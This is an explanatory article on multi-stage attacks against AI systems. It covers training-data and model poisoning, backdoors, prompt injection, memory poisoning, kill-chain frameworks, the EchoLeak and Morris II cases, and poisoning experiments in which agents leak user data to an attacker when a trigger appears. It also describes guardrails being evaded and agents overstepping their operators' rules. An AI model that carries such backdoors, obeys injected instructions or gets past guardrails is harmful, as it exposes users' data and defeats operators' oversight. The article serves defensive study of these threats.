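# Multi-stage attacks on AI systems: data poisoning, runtime disruption and agent misuse in sequence

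## What are the three kinds of attack, and why would an attacker combine them?

An attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an attempt to make it misbehave, stop working or leak information. Data poisoning corrupts a model's training data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Runtime disruption makes a deployed system slow, expensive to run or unavailable. In agent misuse, the attacker uses an agent's own permissions for purposes its operator did not authorise. An agent is a model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools such as a browser, a shell or a company database. In a multi-stage attack, one step creates the conditions for a later one.

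The wider field is usually called adversarial machine learning, and much of its shared vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of these systems. It treats break-ins to the surrounding computers as a matter for ordinary cybersecurity. An intruder can use either kind of attack, and *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) points out that someone already inside a network will often find it easier to tamper with the AI component than to calculate clever inputs for it. In November 2026 NIST released a draft successor to the taxonomy (NIST, 2026) that concentrates on agents and has its own index of attacks on them. The draft is open for comment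 until December 18.

Attacks that use AI against some other target are a separate subject. A preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile lists securing AI systems, defending with AI and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as distinct but overlapping focus areas. A criminal who has a chatbot write phishing emails is using AI as a tool, while one whose email takes control of a company's AI assistant is attacking an AI system, even if the criminal then uses the assistant to reach another target.

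### Where the attacks enter

An office assistant, for example, may be built on a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text. The model's developers gather that text from many public sources, and usually no single party controls all of it. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the content there, as Vassilev and colleagues describe. A downloader can detect the change if the publisher also supplies cryptographic hashes, which work as fingerprints of the original files. Attackers have further openings in later rounds of training, because developers often collect example answers and human ratings from many outside contributors.

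Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Smith and Ingram give the example of a 2017 experiment by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, in which a model mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a yellow square on it. A backdoored model behaves normally on most inputs without the trigger, so a good score on an ordinary accuracy test is little evidence that a model has no backdoor.

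The company that runs the assistant probably adapted another developer's foundation model (a general-purpose model) rather than training its own. An attacker can exploit this by offering a model that already contains a backdoor. This is called model poisoning. It is closely related to data poisoning, but the attacker alters the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have found backdoors that persist through a customer's own fine-tuning (further training for a specific task) and through additional safety training.

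Once the assistant is in service, anyone who can send it requests can attack it. Runtime disruption targets availability, which is other users' timely and reliable access to the system. An energy-latency attack uses inputs that require unusually large amounts of computation, which increases delay and power use. Smith and Ingram also describe attackers who flood a system with false positives, so that it keeps running but its output is much less useful to the people who depend on it.

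In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in the model's input that the model follows against its operator's wishes. The assistant's developer writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the software places before the user's words. The model receives those instructions and everything else in one stream, with no separate channel for data. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. The injection is direct when the attacker is the person using the system, and indirect when the instructions arrive in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The legitimate user is often the victim of an indirect injection.

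Many assistants also use retrieval, in which a search component finds passages relevant to a question in a store of documents and adds them to the model's input. Operators like retrieval because they can update the information an assistant uses without retraining the model. But a hostile document in the store can also influence the model's answers, even if it was never in the training data.

The assistant becomes an agent when it is given tools, which are functions that the software runs when the model calls them, for instance to send a message or query a database. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gives the US government's current definition of an agent as a system that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on those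 surroundings by itself, "in service of a specified goal". (The agencies now write "SI", for super intelligence, where NIST's 2025 taxonomy had "AI".) In practice, an agent runs in a loop in which the model's output selects a tool, the software runs it, and the result goes into the model's next input. A hostile result can therefore steer the agent's next action.

Agents may also have memory. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety and security, distinguishes the short-term context of the current task from long-term stores that provide continuity. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false or hostile content in what an agent stores and later retrieves. This only partly resembles data poisoning, because the model's parameters don't change and the operator can in principle delete the entry.

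Agent misuse requires an adversary. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" for significant actions that break the operator's rules and that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. An agent that oversteps on its own may do just as much damage, but there is no attack to trace.

Operators also put guardrails around these systems, which are separate checks that inspect a model's inputs, outputs or proposed actions. Many guardrails are language models too. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such detectors can also be attacked, and that they may fail when the model they monitor does.

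A single attack can be of two kinds at once, because the three kinds are not separate stages of the life cycle. Data poisoning is defined by where the attacker gets in, runtime disruption by what the attacker achieves, and agent misuse by whose powers the attacker uses. For example, poisoned data can leave a model too inaccurate to use. An attacker can also use an indirect prompt injection to tell an assistant that it may not use its search function, which disables part of the service.

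### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, can reach and knows. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into availability breakdown, integrity violation (making the system produce what the attacker wants instead of what it was designed to produce) and privacy compromise. For generative systems they add "misuse enablement", which means bypassing the owner's restrictions on what a model will produce. This differs from agent misuse, because someone who persuades a chatbot to write forbidden text isn't using anyone else's permissions.

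Access is the most useful part of a threat model for thinking about combinations, because different steps often need different kinds of it. These are four of the kinds of access in the taxonomy:

| Access | What the attacker controls | Attacks it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Some of the examples a model learns from | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
| Model control | A model's parameters, for instance through openly released weights | Model poisoning, removal of safety training |
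| Resource control | Documents or web pages a model reads while running | Indirect prompt injection |
| Query access | Requests to the running model | Direct prompt injection, energy-latency attacks, extraction of model details |

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, architecture and settings, to black-box, where the attacker sees little beyond the system's answers. Most real attackers are nearer the black-box end, but researchers study the white-box case because it tests a system against the worst adversary it could face. An adaptive attack tests a defence in the same way, using an attacker who knows the defence and adjusts to it. Vassilev and colleagues note that new defences often look very powerful until someone tries an attack the designers had not foreseen.

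Testers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reaches a defined goal. If an agent opens a hostile document in 80 of 100 trials but sends out confidential data in only 10, the attack success rate is 80% or 10%, depending on which event the tester counts. Multi-stage attacks are especially prone to this ambiguity because each stage has its own success rate, and only the final one may matter to the victim.

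### Coexisting attacks, sequences and independent attackers

Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the purpose was to let other malicious emails through undetected. The attack was a sequence, in which the poisoning had little value except to help the later emails.

With small changes, the story would no longer describe a multi-stage attack. If somebody had flooded Google's mail servers in the same week without affecting how the filter classified mail, two attacks would merely have coexisted on one system. An unconnected spammer might also have sent a batch of mail just after the filter got worse, and benefited without knowing why. The effects of independent attackers would then have combined without anyone planning it.

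A little probability makes the distinction exact. Let A be the success of the earlier step and B the success of the later one. The earlier step helps the later one if

P(B | A) > P(B | not A),

and it does so because A changed something that B depends on. For attacks that merely coexist, the two probabilities are equal. The lucky spammer satisfies the inequality just as well as the planner does, so no measurement of success rates can establish that a single attacker designed the whole thing. That takes evidence about who acted and what they intended.

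A backdoor attack already has two stages. The attacker plants the backdoor during training and must then get the trigger into the deployed model's input. In the NIST taxonomy, backdoor attacks are the only ones that require control over both training data and inputs after deployment.

In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) observe that most research studies each attack alone. They tested pairs of attacks on image classifiers, in which a "support" attack strengthens a "primary" one. In one pair, the support attack estimated how common an attribute was in the training set. The attackers used that estimate to build a balanced dataset for the primary attack, which guesses the attribute for individual images. On one standard model and dataset, the primary attack's accuracy rose from 0.500 to 0.894. In another pair, the primary attack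 guessed whether a given image had been in the training set, and the support attack supplied slightly altered images that provoke mistakes. Accuracy rose from 0.664 to 0.851. A different support attack raised the same primary attack's accuracy only from 0.631 to 0.669, so the benefit depends heavily on the pairing.

These gains are real, but they come from attacks that extract information from finished models. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out backdoors and other training-time attacks, and none of their pairs involves an agent. Their results are much stronger evidence that combining attacks can help an attacker than that any particular route from poisoned data to a hijacked agent would work.

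### Reasons to combine, and reasons not to

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), a security vendor's catalogue of 40 attack techniques, notes that techniques often serve as intermediate steps in more complex attacks. An early step is attractive partly because it can lie dormant. For example, a backdoor with a rare trigger can sit in a model through testing and deployment until the attacker chooses to use it.

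An early step can also weaken a later check, as the Gmail attackers hoped, or give the attacker knowledge to use in a later attack. In model extraction, an attacker works out a model's architecture or parameters from its responses. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as often "not an end goal but a step toward other attacks". An attacker who started with black-box access can then mount stronger attacks that require knowledge of the model's internals.

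Agents give attackers a further reason to combine attacks, because a wrong output can become an action. Qi and colleagues compare the effects of the same prompt injection on a chatbot and on an agent with tools. The chatbot may produce misleading text, which a person can still disregard, whereas the injection can lead the agent to execute unauthorised code or steal data, and the person may learn of it only afterwards. An attacker who can already corrupt a model's output therefore gains a good deal when the operator connects that model to tools.

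Combining attacks also has drawbacks, which get less attention. A two-step attack works with probability P(A) × P(B | A), and each extra step adds another factor. If each of three steps has a 50% chance of succeeding once the previous ones have, the whole attack succeeds one time in eight. Each step also gives the defender another chance to notice the attack. Poisoning is an awkward first step because it requires some control over the training process, and Vassilev and colleagues consider such attacks difficult to mount in the real world. The documented cases they list, including Gmail's, mostly involved systems that kept learning from data the public sent them. An attacker who can get the same result with one malicious email has little reason to start by poisoning the training data.

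## How do threat models put the stages in order?

Security teams model a multi-stage attack as a kill chain, an ordered list of stages, to find the points where they can interrupt it. The term comes from the military, where it meant the steps from finding a target to striking it. In 2011 the defence company Lockheed Martin applied the idea to computer intrusions, with seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious file), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Lockheed Martin reasoned that an intruder has to complete all seven, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them.

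ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruder behaviour from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, orders the stages more loosely. It is a matrix whose columns are tactics, meaning an attacker's immediate aims, such as getting in or staying in. Each column lists techniques for achieving that aim. The October 2026 release has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for enterprise networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The columns roughly follow the order of a typical intrusion, but attackers don't have to follow it. For example, an intruder may run a port scan, a probe for open network services, before getting a foothold or midway through the attack, according to the security company CyCraft. The threat models for AI borrow from both traditions.

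### The seven stages of promptware

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompt injection has grown from a trick for changing a chatbot's answers into a way of delivering malware. It calls the malicious inputs "promptware". Several of its seven stages share names with stages in Lockheed Martin's kill chain, but the meanings sometimes differ.

Initial access is the prompt injection. It begins when the attacker plants instructions, for instance in a calendar invitation, and ends when those instructions reach the model's context window, the material the model can take into account at one time. In an indirect injection, one malicious web page can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

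Privilege escalation means jailbreaking, which is getting a model to do things that its training or its operator's instructions would otherwise make it refuse. Privilege here means which of its existing abilities the model will use, whereas on an ordinary computer it means what an account is allowed to do. An attacker can skip this stage if the injected instructions require only actions the model would take anyway.

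In Lockheed Martin's chain, the attacker carries out reconnaissance first. In the promptware chain, reconnaissance happens after entry, when the injected prompt gets the model to work out which files, tools and other agents it can reach. This helps an attacker who cannot know in advance which application will read a hostile page. Most attackers in the published cases targeted a particular product and planned the later steps beforehand, so they didn't need this step.

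Persistence means the hostile instructions survive beyond a single exchange. Brodt and colleagues call the weaker form retrieval-dependent. The text sits in a mailbox or document store and takes effect only when a search brings it up. Memory poisoning can give an attacker the stronger, retrieval-independent form, because some assistants add saved memories to every new conversation.

Command and control lets the attacker keep sending new instructions. It requires persistence and an application that fetches material from the internet. Lateral movement is the spread of the attack to other agents, applications or users. In Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, a hostile email made an email assistant copy the injected text into outgoing messages, which carried it to other people's assistants.

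In the actions on objective stage, the attacker does what they set out to do, such as stealing data, making a fraudulent payment or controlling a device in someone's home. The application's permissions limit the damage. If the attacker can run code on the host computer, a conventional intrusion may start there, with its own kill chain.

### The review of 36 cases

Brodt and colleagues applied these stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Their table by period gives the following distribution:

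| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 |

In this table, 22 of the 36 cases crossed four or more stages. No case crossed more than five. A case-by-case count from the paper's longer table also gives 22, although the abstract gives "at least twenty-one" and the introduction gives at least fifteen, which is the number for the last period alone.

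The paper describes a steady evolution towards longer attacks, which its cases partly support. None of the 2023 cases involved persistence or lateral movement, and many later ones did, but there are only three cases from 2023. Between 2024 and the last period, the share of cases with four or more stages rose from 58% to 71%, and two more such cases among the twelve from 2024 would have erased the difference. The cases were also selected for prominence, and most were demonstrations by security researchers. Over the same years, assistants acquired memory, tools and access to company documents, without which several of the later stages would have been impossible to demonstrate. The trend is therefore better evidence of what attackers could now do than of what criminals are doing.

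Some stages appear much more often than others. All 36 cases include initial access and an action on objective, and 33 include some form of privilege escalation. Persistence appears in 17, lateral movement in 11, command and control in two and reconnaissance in one. Nearly every case therefore has the same three stages, and adding persistence or lateral movement is usually what brings the total to four.

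The two cases of command and control are an October 2024 demonstration against ChatGPT and the Reprompt attack on Microsoft Copilot, published in January 2026. In several other cases, the researchers used a prompt injection only to run code, then relied on conventional malware for remote control.

### Other ways to order an attack

The chipmaker NVIDIA sets out a shorter chain in *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*. In the recon stage, the attacker maps the system. In the poison stage, the attacker places malicious input where the model will eventually process it. The hijack stage begins when the model takes in that input and its output starts to serve the attacker. The persist stage is much the same as in the promptware chain. In the impact stage, the output affects systems, data or people beyond the model.

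NVIDIA adds a loop for agents, called iterate/pivot. An attacker who has hijacked an agent can use it to poison more sources, can rewrite its goals, or can make it fetch new instructions on each pass. The loop includes lateral movement and command and control, which Brodt and colleagues treat as separate stages. NVIDIA also lists defences for each stage. For the persist stage, these include letting users see and delete what an assistant has stored about them.

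ATLAS, MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for AI systems, began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. Like ATT&CK, it is a matrix. The sequences are in its case studies, which list the techniques used in an incident in order. MITRE's data file for release 2026.05, last modified on May 27, contains 16 tactics and 101 techniques. The training company EC-Council counts 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, along with 57 case studies and 35 mitigations.

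ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now publishes monthly and has expanded its coverage of agents. MITRE also labels each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, depending on the evidence for it. "Feasible" means it has worked in a research or academic setting. The labels let readers separate laboratory results from better-established threats.

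In Cisco's framework of December 2025, Chang and colleagues group techniques under 19 attacker objectives instead of arranging them in a chain. They also relate threats to the life cycle of the AI system, from data collection through training to operation and incident response. An attack can follow a quite different order. For example, an attacker might first probe a running model and then use what they learned to poison its next round of training.

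Chang and colleagues also compare their framework with others on seven dimensions and give their own a "yes" on all seven. They give ATLAS a "no" for multi-agent systems and tools, but MITRE had added techniques for agents to it three months earlier, so the comparison is a poor guide to what ATLAS covers today.

Robots call for a different model, because a wrong output can turn into a physical movement. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, reviewed 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, collected up to August 2026. (An embodied agent is one that acts through a physical body, such as a robot.) They describe an attack as

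A = ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩,

where B₀ is the first trust boundary the attacker breaches, M is the method, P = (B₁, …, Bₖ) is the path through further boundaries, and E is the final effect. A trust boundary is a point where information passes into a part of the system with more power over decisions or actions. The authors distinguish twelve places where an attack can enter.

One example begins with hostile text in a robot's surroundings. The camera reads the text correctly, but the robot mistakenly treats it as an instruction and changes its plan, which leads to an action with a physical effect. The entry point is therefore the physical scene rather than the camera. Classifying attacks by entry, propagation and consequence keeps an analyst from blaming the motor controls for every dangerous movement.

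### Where poisoning, disruption and agent misuse fit

The promptware chain does not cover training-data corruption, because Brodt and colleagues define promptware as input that manipulates a model at inference time, when a trained model is producing output. If an attacker planted a backdoor during training and later triggered it with a web page, the chain would begin with the web page. An analyst who used only the promptware chain would miss the step that made the attack possible.

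NVIDIA's poison stage includes corrupted training data as well as prompt injection. This makes it much broader than "data poisoning", and months may pass between poison and hijack. Poisoning repeated across successive rounds of training would all count as one stage. ATLAS lists the technique Poison Training Data under two tactics, resource development and persistence. Chang and colleagues treat poisoning as a compromise of data and model integrity, and place it in the training phase.

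Liu, Guo and colleagues handle backdoors most precisely. They treat the model, its data and its supply chain as the entry point, and record the trigger separately as a later point on the path. One of their chains runs from a poisoned model, through something the robot sees, to a malicious action. Sixteen of their 58 attack records involve this entry point.

Threat models give runtime disruption less attention. The promptware chain has no separate stage for it, though one of the 36 cases, from August 2024, has denial of service as an outcome. NVIDIA's examples of impact are changes to files and settings, financial transactions, data theft and messages sent in someone else's name, and don't include a slow or unavailable service. ATLAS lists Denial of AI Service under its impact tactic, and Chang and colleagues include availability attacks in their definition of AI security. For robots, Liu,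 Guo and colleagues have an entry point for execution control and availability, but they use it only when the attacker acts on them directly, for example by making a robot freeze.

Most of these placements treat disruption as the end of an attack. But an attacker might overload a guardrail early on so that a later action goes through unchecked, and these models give little guidance on where to place that kind of disruption.

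Agent misuse is much better covered, but it is spread over several stages. In the promptware chain, it appears mainly in lateral movement and actions on objective, because both depend on the permissions the operator gave the application. In NVIDIA's threat model, it starts at hijack, when the attacker chooses which tools the model calls, and continues through the loop to impact. The agent techniques that MITRE added to ATLAS in September 2025, developed with the security company Zenity, fall under several tactics. Chang and colleagues list tool and agent misuse among runtime manipulations.

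In the robot threat model, misuse is part of the attack path. The critical boundary is where an AI model's output becomes a tool call or a robot skill, and half of the 58 attack records involve it.

### EchoLeak in two frameworks

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025, reported it to Microsoft, and published the details that June, after the flaw had been dealt with (SiliconANGLE, 2025). An outsider could have stolen confidential data by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack as a chain of several bypasses, one of which evaded Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections.

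Brodt and colleagues include EchoLeak among their 36 cases and give it four stages. NVIDIA's own worked example is a similar attack, in which a hostile forum post enters a document store and later causes other users' data to leak. If EchoLeak is read in the same way, the two frameworks line up like this:

| Event | Promptware kill chain | NVIDIA's AI kill chain |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker studies Copilot | No stage | Recon |
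| The hostile email arrives | Initial access | Poison |
| Copilot processes the email and follows it | Privilege escalation | Hijack |
| The email stays available for retrieval | Persistence | Persist |
| Confidential data leaves the company | Actions on objective | Impact |

The match is only approximate, because initial access lasts until the email's text enters the model's context, whereas NVIDIA counts that moment as part of hijack.

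The privilege escalation entry is also debatable. Brodt and colleagues define that stage as a jailbreak, but for EchoLeak they record only that Copilot automatically mixed retrieved material into its input. That sounds more like an ordinary design feature than a model overcoming its training to refuse. The bypassed classifier doesn't count as privilege escalation either, because they treat evading input filters as part of initial access. A stricter reader could give EchoLeak three stages, which would lower the review's total from 22 to 21.

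### Skipped stages, branching paths and harm

Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can skip or merge stages, or carry out several at once. They offer the chain as an aid to thinking, not a rigid scheme. This is sensible, but it weakens the original argument for kill chains, because blocking a stage stops only the attacks that need it. A perfect defence against command and control through prompts would have affected two of the 36 cases, and a perfect defence against reconnaissance would have affected one.

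The threat models share only the entry and the final action. For entry, NVIDIA advises defenders to "assume prompt injection", so the most dependable place to interrupt an attack is probably the point where a model's output becomes an action. Blocking the middle stages still helps, since an attack that cannot persist or spread does less damage, but a defender may not get the chance.

A linear chain also leaves out branches. Suppose a hostile document can lead to a theft by two routes, one through an agent's memory and one through a message to a second agent, and the defender blocks each route nine times out of ten. If the two defences fail independently, an attacker who tries both routes succeeds in 1 − 0.9² = 19% of attempts, nearly twice the 10% rate for either route alone. Adding an alternative route therefore makes an attack more likely to succeed, whereas adding a step to a sequence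 makes it less likely. NVIDIA's loop captures some of this branching, but the path in the robot model does not, because it is a single list of boundaries.

Graphs suit the problem better than lists of stages. MITRE's Attack Flow tool, now in its fourth version, lets defenders turn the evidence from an incident into connected flows, according to MITRE's *Blog Posts*. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS techniques, drew the flows and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. A chokepoint shared by every route matters more to a defender than a stage that merely comes early. But a graph takes more work to build and is specific to one system, while a team can apply a list of five or seven stages to a new product in an afternoon.

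The number of stages is a poor guide to harm. In November 2024 someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over about $47,000. Brodt and colleagues count three stages in that case and five in Morris II, a research demonstration. EchoLeak has a persistence stage because an email stays in a mailbox, which requires no extra effort from the attacker. A stage in these models is a function within the attack, and one message can perform several, so an attacker may not face four separate obstacles in a four-stage attack.

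Counting papers is no better for estimating harm. Only two of the 58 attack records that Liu, Guo and colleagues collected involve an agent's context or memory, yet they expect that entry point to become more important as robots acquire long-term memory. They warn that such counts measure researchers' attention, not the probability of an attack. An operator can estimate harm better by asking what the application is permitted to do and how many other systems will act on its output.

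## How can corrupted training data prepare a later attack?

Corrupted training data can prepare a later attack by leaving a backdoor in the finished model. For the later attack to work, the backdoor must survive any further training, and the deployed model must be able to do something harmful. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a model with no network access can't send data to anyone, whatever its parameters contain.

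### How a backdoor forms and stays silent

During training, software adjusts a model's parameters a little at a time to make the training examples more probable. A poisoned example pairs the trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants, so the model gradually learns to associate the two. For an agent, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write the result as

π(o) = π†(o) if t ∈ o, and π(o) = π*(o) otherwise,

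where o is what the agent observes, t is the trigger, π* is the agent's normal way of choosing actions and π† is the malicious one.

The backdoor stays inactive because its trigger is rare. Clean examples almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it. Some researchers also test the model on strings that resemble the trigger. If it behaves normally on those, a user is unlikely to activate the backdoor by accident.

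Training on clean data can weaken a backdoor as a side effect, because all of a model's behaviours share the same parameters. Developers usually train a model in several stages, starting with pretraining on a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model from example requests and answers, and preference training uses pairs of answers to teach it which kind people prefer. The stages after pretraining are called post-training. An attacker who poisons one stage usually has no control over the next.

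### Do larger models need more poison?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the pretraining data. Under that assumption, poisoning a larger model would take more poisoned documents, because larger models train on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The larger models trained on proportionally more clean text, about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter.

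The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, or how improbable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. Poisoning 0.1% of the text, as Zhang and colleagues did in an earlier experiment, would have required roughly 600 times as many tokens.

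Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, they resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

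Within the range of model sizes tested, attacking a larger model did not require more poisoned documents. The behaviour tested, producing gibberish, is more useful for disrupting a service than for hijacking an agent. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, says it is still unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It adds that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safety training.

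In concurrent work, Boisvert and colleagues put 200 poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data of agents with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The attack, which aimed to trigger a harmful action rather than gibberish, succeeded in 47% of trials on the smallest model and in more than 99% on each of the others. These results give no sign that larger models are harder to poison, but they test only model size because the amount of clean data stayed the same.

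### Corrupting two stages of post-training

Most experiments poison a single stage of training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned one or more stages in sequence, using Llama 3 8B and the 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameter versions of Qwen3. They began with supervised fine-tuning, then used one of two preference-training methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The other method trains a separate reward model to score answers, then uses proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the language model to earn high scores.

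The researchers poisoned the training data to make the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained the trigger. In the fine-tuning data, they replaced some refusals with compliant answers where the prompt contained the trigger. In the preference data, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers for such prompts.

Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, about 90 of 4,500, was enough to produce an attack success rate above 90% immediately after fine-tuning. Clean preference training with either DPO or PPO then brought the rate close to zero in all four models. A developer who tested the model at this point would reasonably conclude that poisoning the first stage didn't matter much.

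Sanderson and colleagues call this conclusion the "single-attacker illusion". The tester examines an attack on each stage separately, finds each one weak and underestimates what they can do together. Their results for the smallest model with DPO show how the two stages interact:

| Share of refusal examples poisoned | Share of preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
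| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

They describe the effect with DPO as additive, because poison at each stage contributes to the attack. This is a loose use of the word. If S(a, b) is the success rate with an amount a of poison in the first stage and b in the second, and an unpoisoned model has a success rate of zero, a strictly additive effect would mean

S(a, b) = S(a, 0) + S(0, b).

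But S(a, 0) was zero here, so if the two stages' effects simply added together, the first-stage poison would contribute nothing. It did help the attack, but only when the second stage was also poisoned.

The advantage of splitting the poison is also smaller than the phrase "single-attacker illusion" implies, since poisoning the preference data alone worked 92.8% of the time. The researchers treat the second and third rows as having the same 1.5% poisoning budget, but the percentages refer to two different datasets, so the number of poisoned examples may differ.

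The result was clearer with PPO. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data had almost no effect, and the same was true of poisoning only the preference data, even at 5%. When the researchers poisoned both, the attack largely succeeded on the larger models but failed completely on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. They call this effect complementary because each part depends on the other. This is good evidence that one poisoning step can create the conditions for another.

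These strong results are for a single adversary who uses the same trigger at both stages. The researchers also used the Llama model to simulate two adversaries who had different triggers and did not know about each other. With DPO, the second adversary's trigger had a large effect and the first adversary's had a small one. When both triggers were present, the model behaved much as it did with the second trigger alone. With PPO, the first trigger had no measurable effect and the second had almost none. Two unconnected attackers who poisoned the same model would therefore have gained little from each other.

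Sanderson and colleagues also conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it. Their main experiments don't establish this, because the preference data in the successful combinations was already poisoned, so the backdoor never had to survive a clean stage. In a more direct test, they used poisoned fine-tuning, then clean DPO, then PPO with a poisoned reward model. The clean stage largely suppressed the backdoor, and the later poison did not revive it. However, a backdoor planted during DPO did persist through PPO with a poisoned reward model.

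### From training data to a misused agent

The work of Boisvert and colleagues most clearly links poisoned training data to agent misuse, because the planted behaviour is an action. When the trigger appears, the agent sends the user's private information to a server the attacker controls. The agent is allowed to use the tool that sends the data, but the attacker has changed when it uses the tool and what it sends.

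Developers often train agents on traces, which are records of what an earlier agent observed and did. The researchers considered three ways to exploit this:

- In direct data poisoning, the attacker supplies some of the traces.
- With a backdoored base model, the attacker publishes a compromised model, which the developer downloads and fine-tunes on clean data.
- In environment poisoning, the attacker tampers with a web page or tool that the developer's own "teacher" agent uses while it collects traces. A prompt injection makes the teacher perform the malicious action, and the developer then trains a smaller "student" on the record.

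They tested all three on two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, agents call tools to handle customer requests for a simulated shop or airline, and in WebArena, agents carry out tasks on websites.

With direct poisoning on τ-Bench, adding 100 malicious traces to about 4,000 clean ones led the agent to leak data in 97% of trials. The threshold was sharp, since 40 traces had no effect and 80 gave a success rate of only 1%. On WebArena, 454 poisoned samples in a dataset of about 45,000 gave a success rate of 99%.

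The backdoors in the base models survived fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena. However, the researchers used high poison rates, 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena, so the test is a poor guide to how long a backdoor planted at a lower rate would last.

Environment poisoning is the most interesting of the three because the attacker needs no access to the training set. It succeeded 100% of the time on τ-Bench and about 92% of the time on WebArena, where the malicious traces first had to pass two rounds of automated filtering. The trigger was the same prompt injection that had fooled the teacher, but training on the poisoned traces made the students much more vulnerable to it. Before that training, the injection worked on them 17% and 41% of the time.

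The poisoning was hard to notice from the agents' ordinary work, because poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data, and more than the untrained models. A different malicious action was easier to notice. When the trigger sent a web agent to the attacker's site, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks.

Reinforcement learning didn't remove the backdoor either. The researchers trained a poisoned τ-Bench agent further on clean tasks. Its task success rose from about 35% to 45%, while attack success stayed at 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in this training, so nothing prompted the agent to leak anything, and the reward depended only on whether it finished the task.

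Boisvert and colleagues then tried several safeguards, including four guardrail models that screened the training data before use. For direct poisoning, the best of these models caught less than 8% of the malicious samples on either benchmark, and it also flagged 52% of the harmless τ-Bench data. Another result was better: AprielGuard caught 69% of the poisoned samples in the web test of environment poisoning, with no false alarms, but more than 370 poisoned samples would still have remained. The researchers consider this enough for an attack because 225 had some effect in the direct-poisoning test. They infer this from a test with a different trigger, however, and not from retraining an agent on the filtered data.

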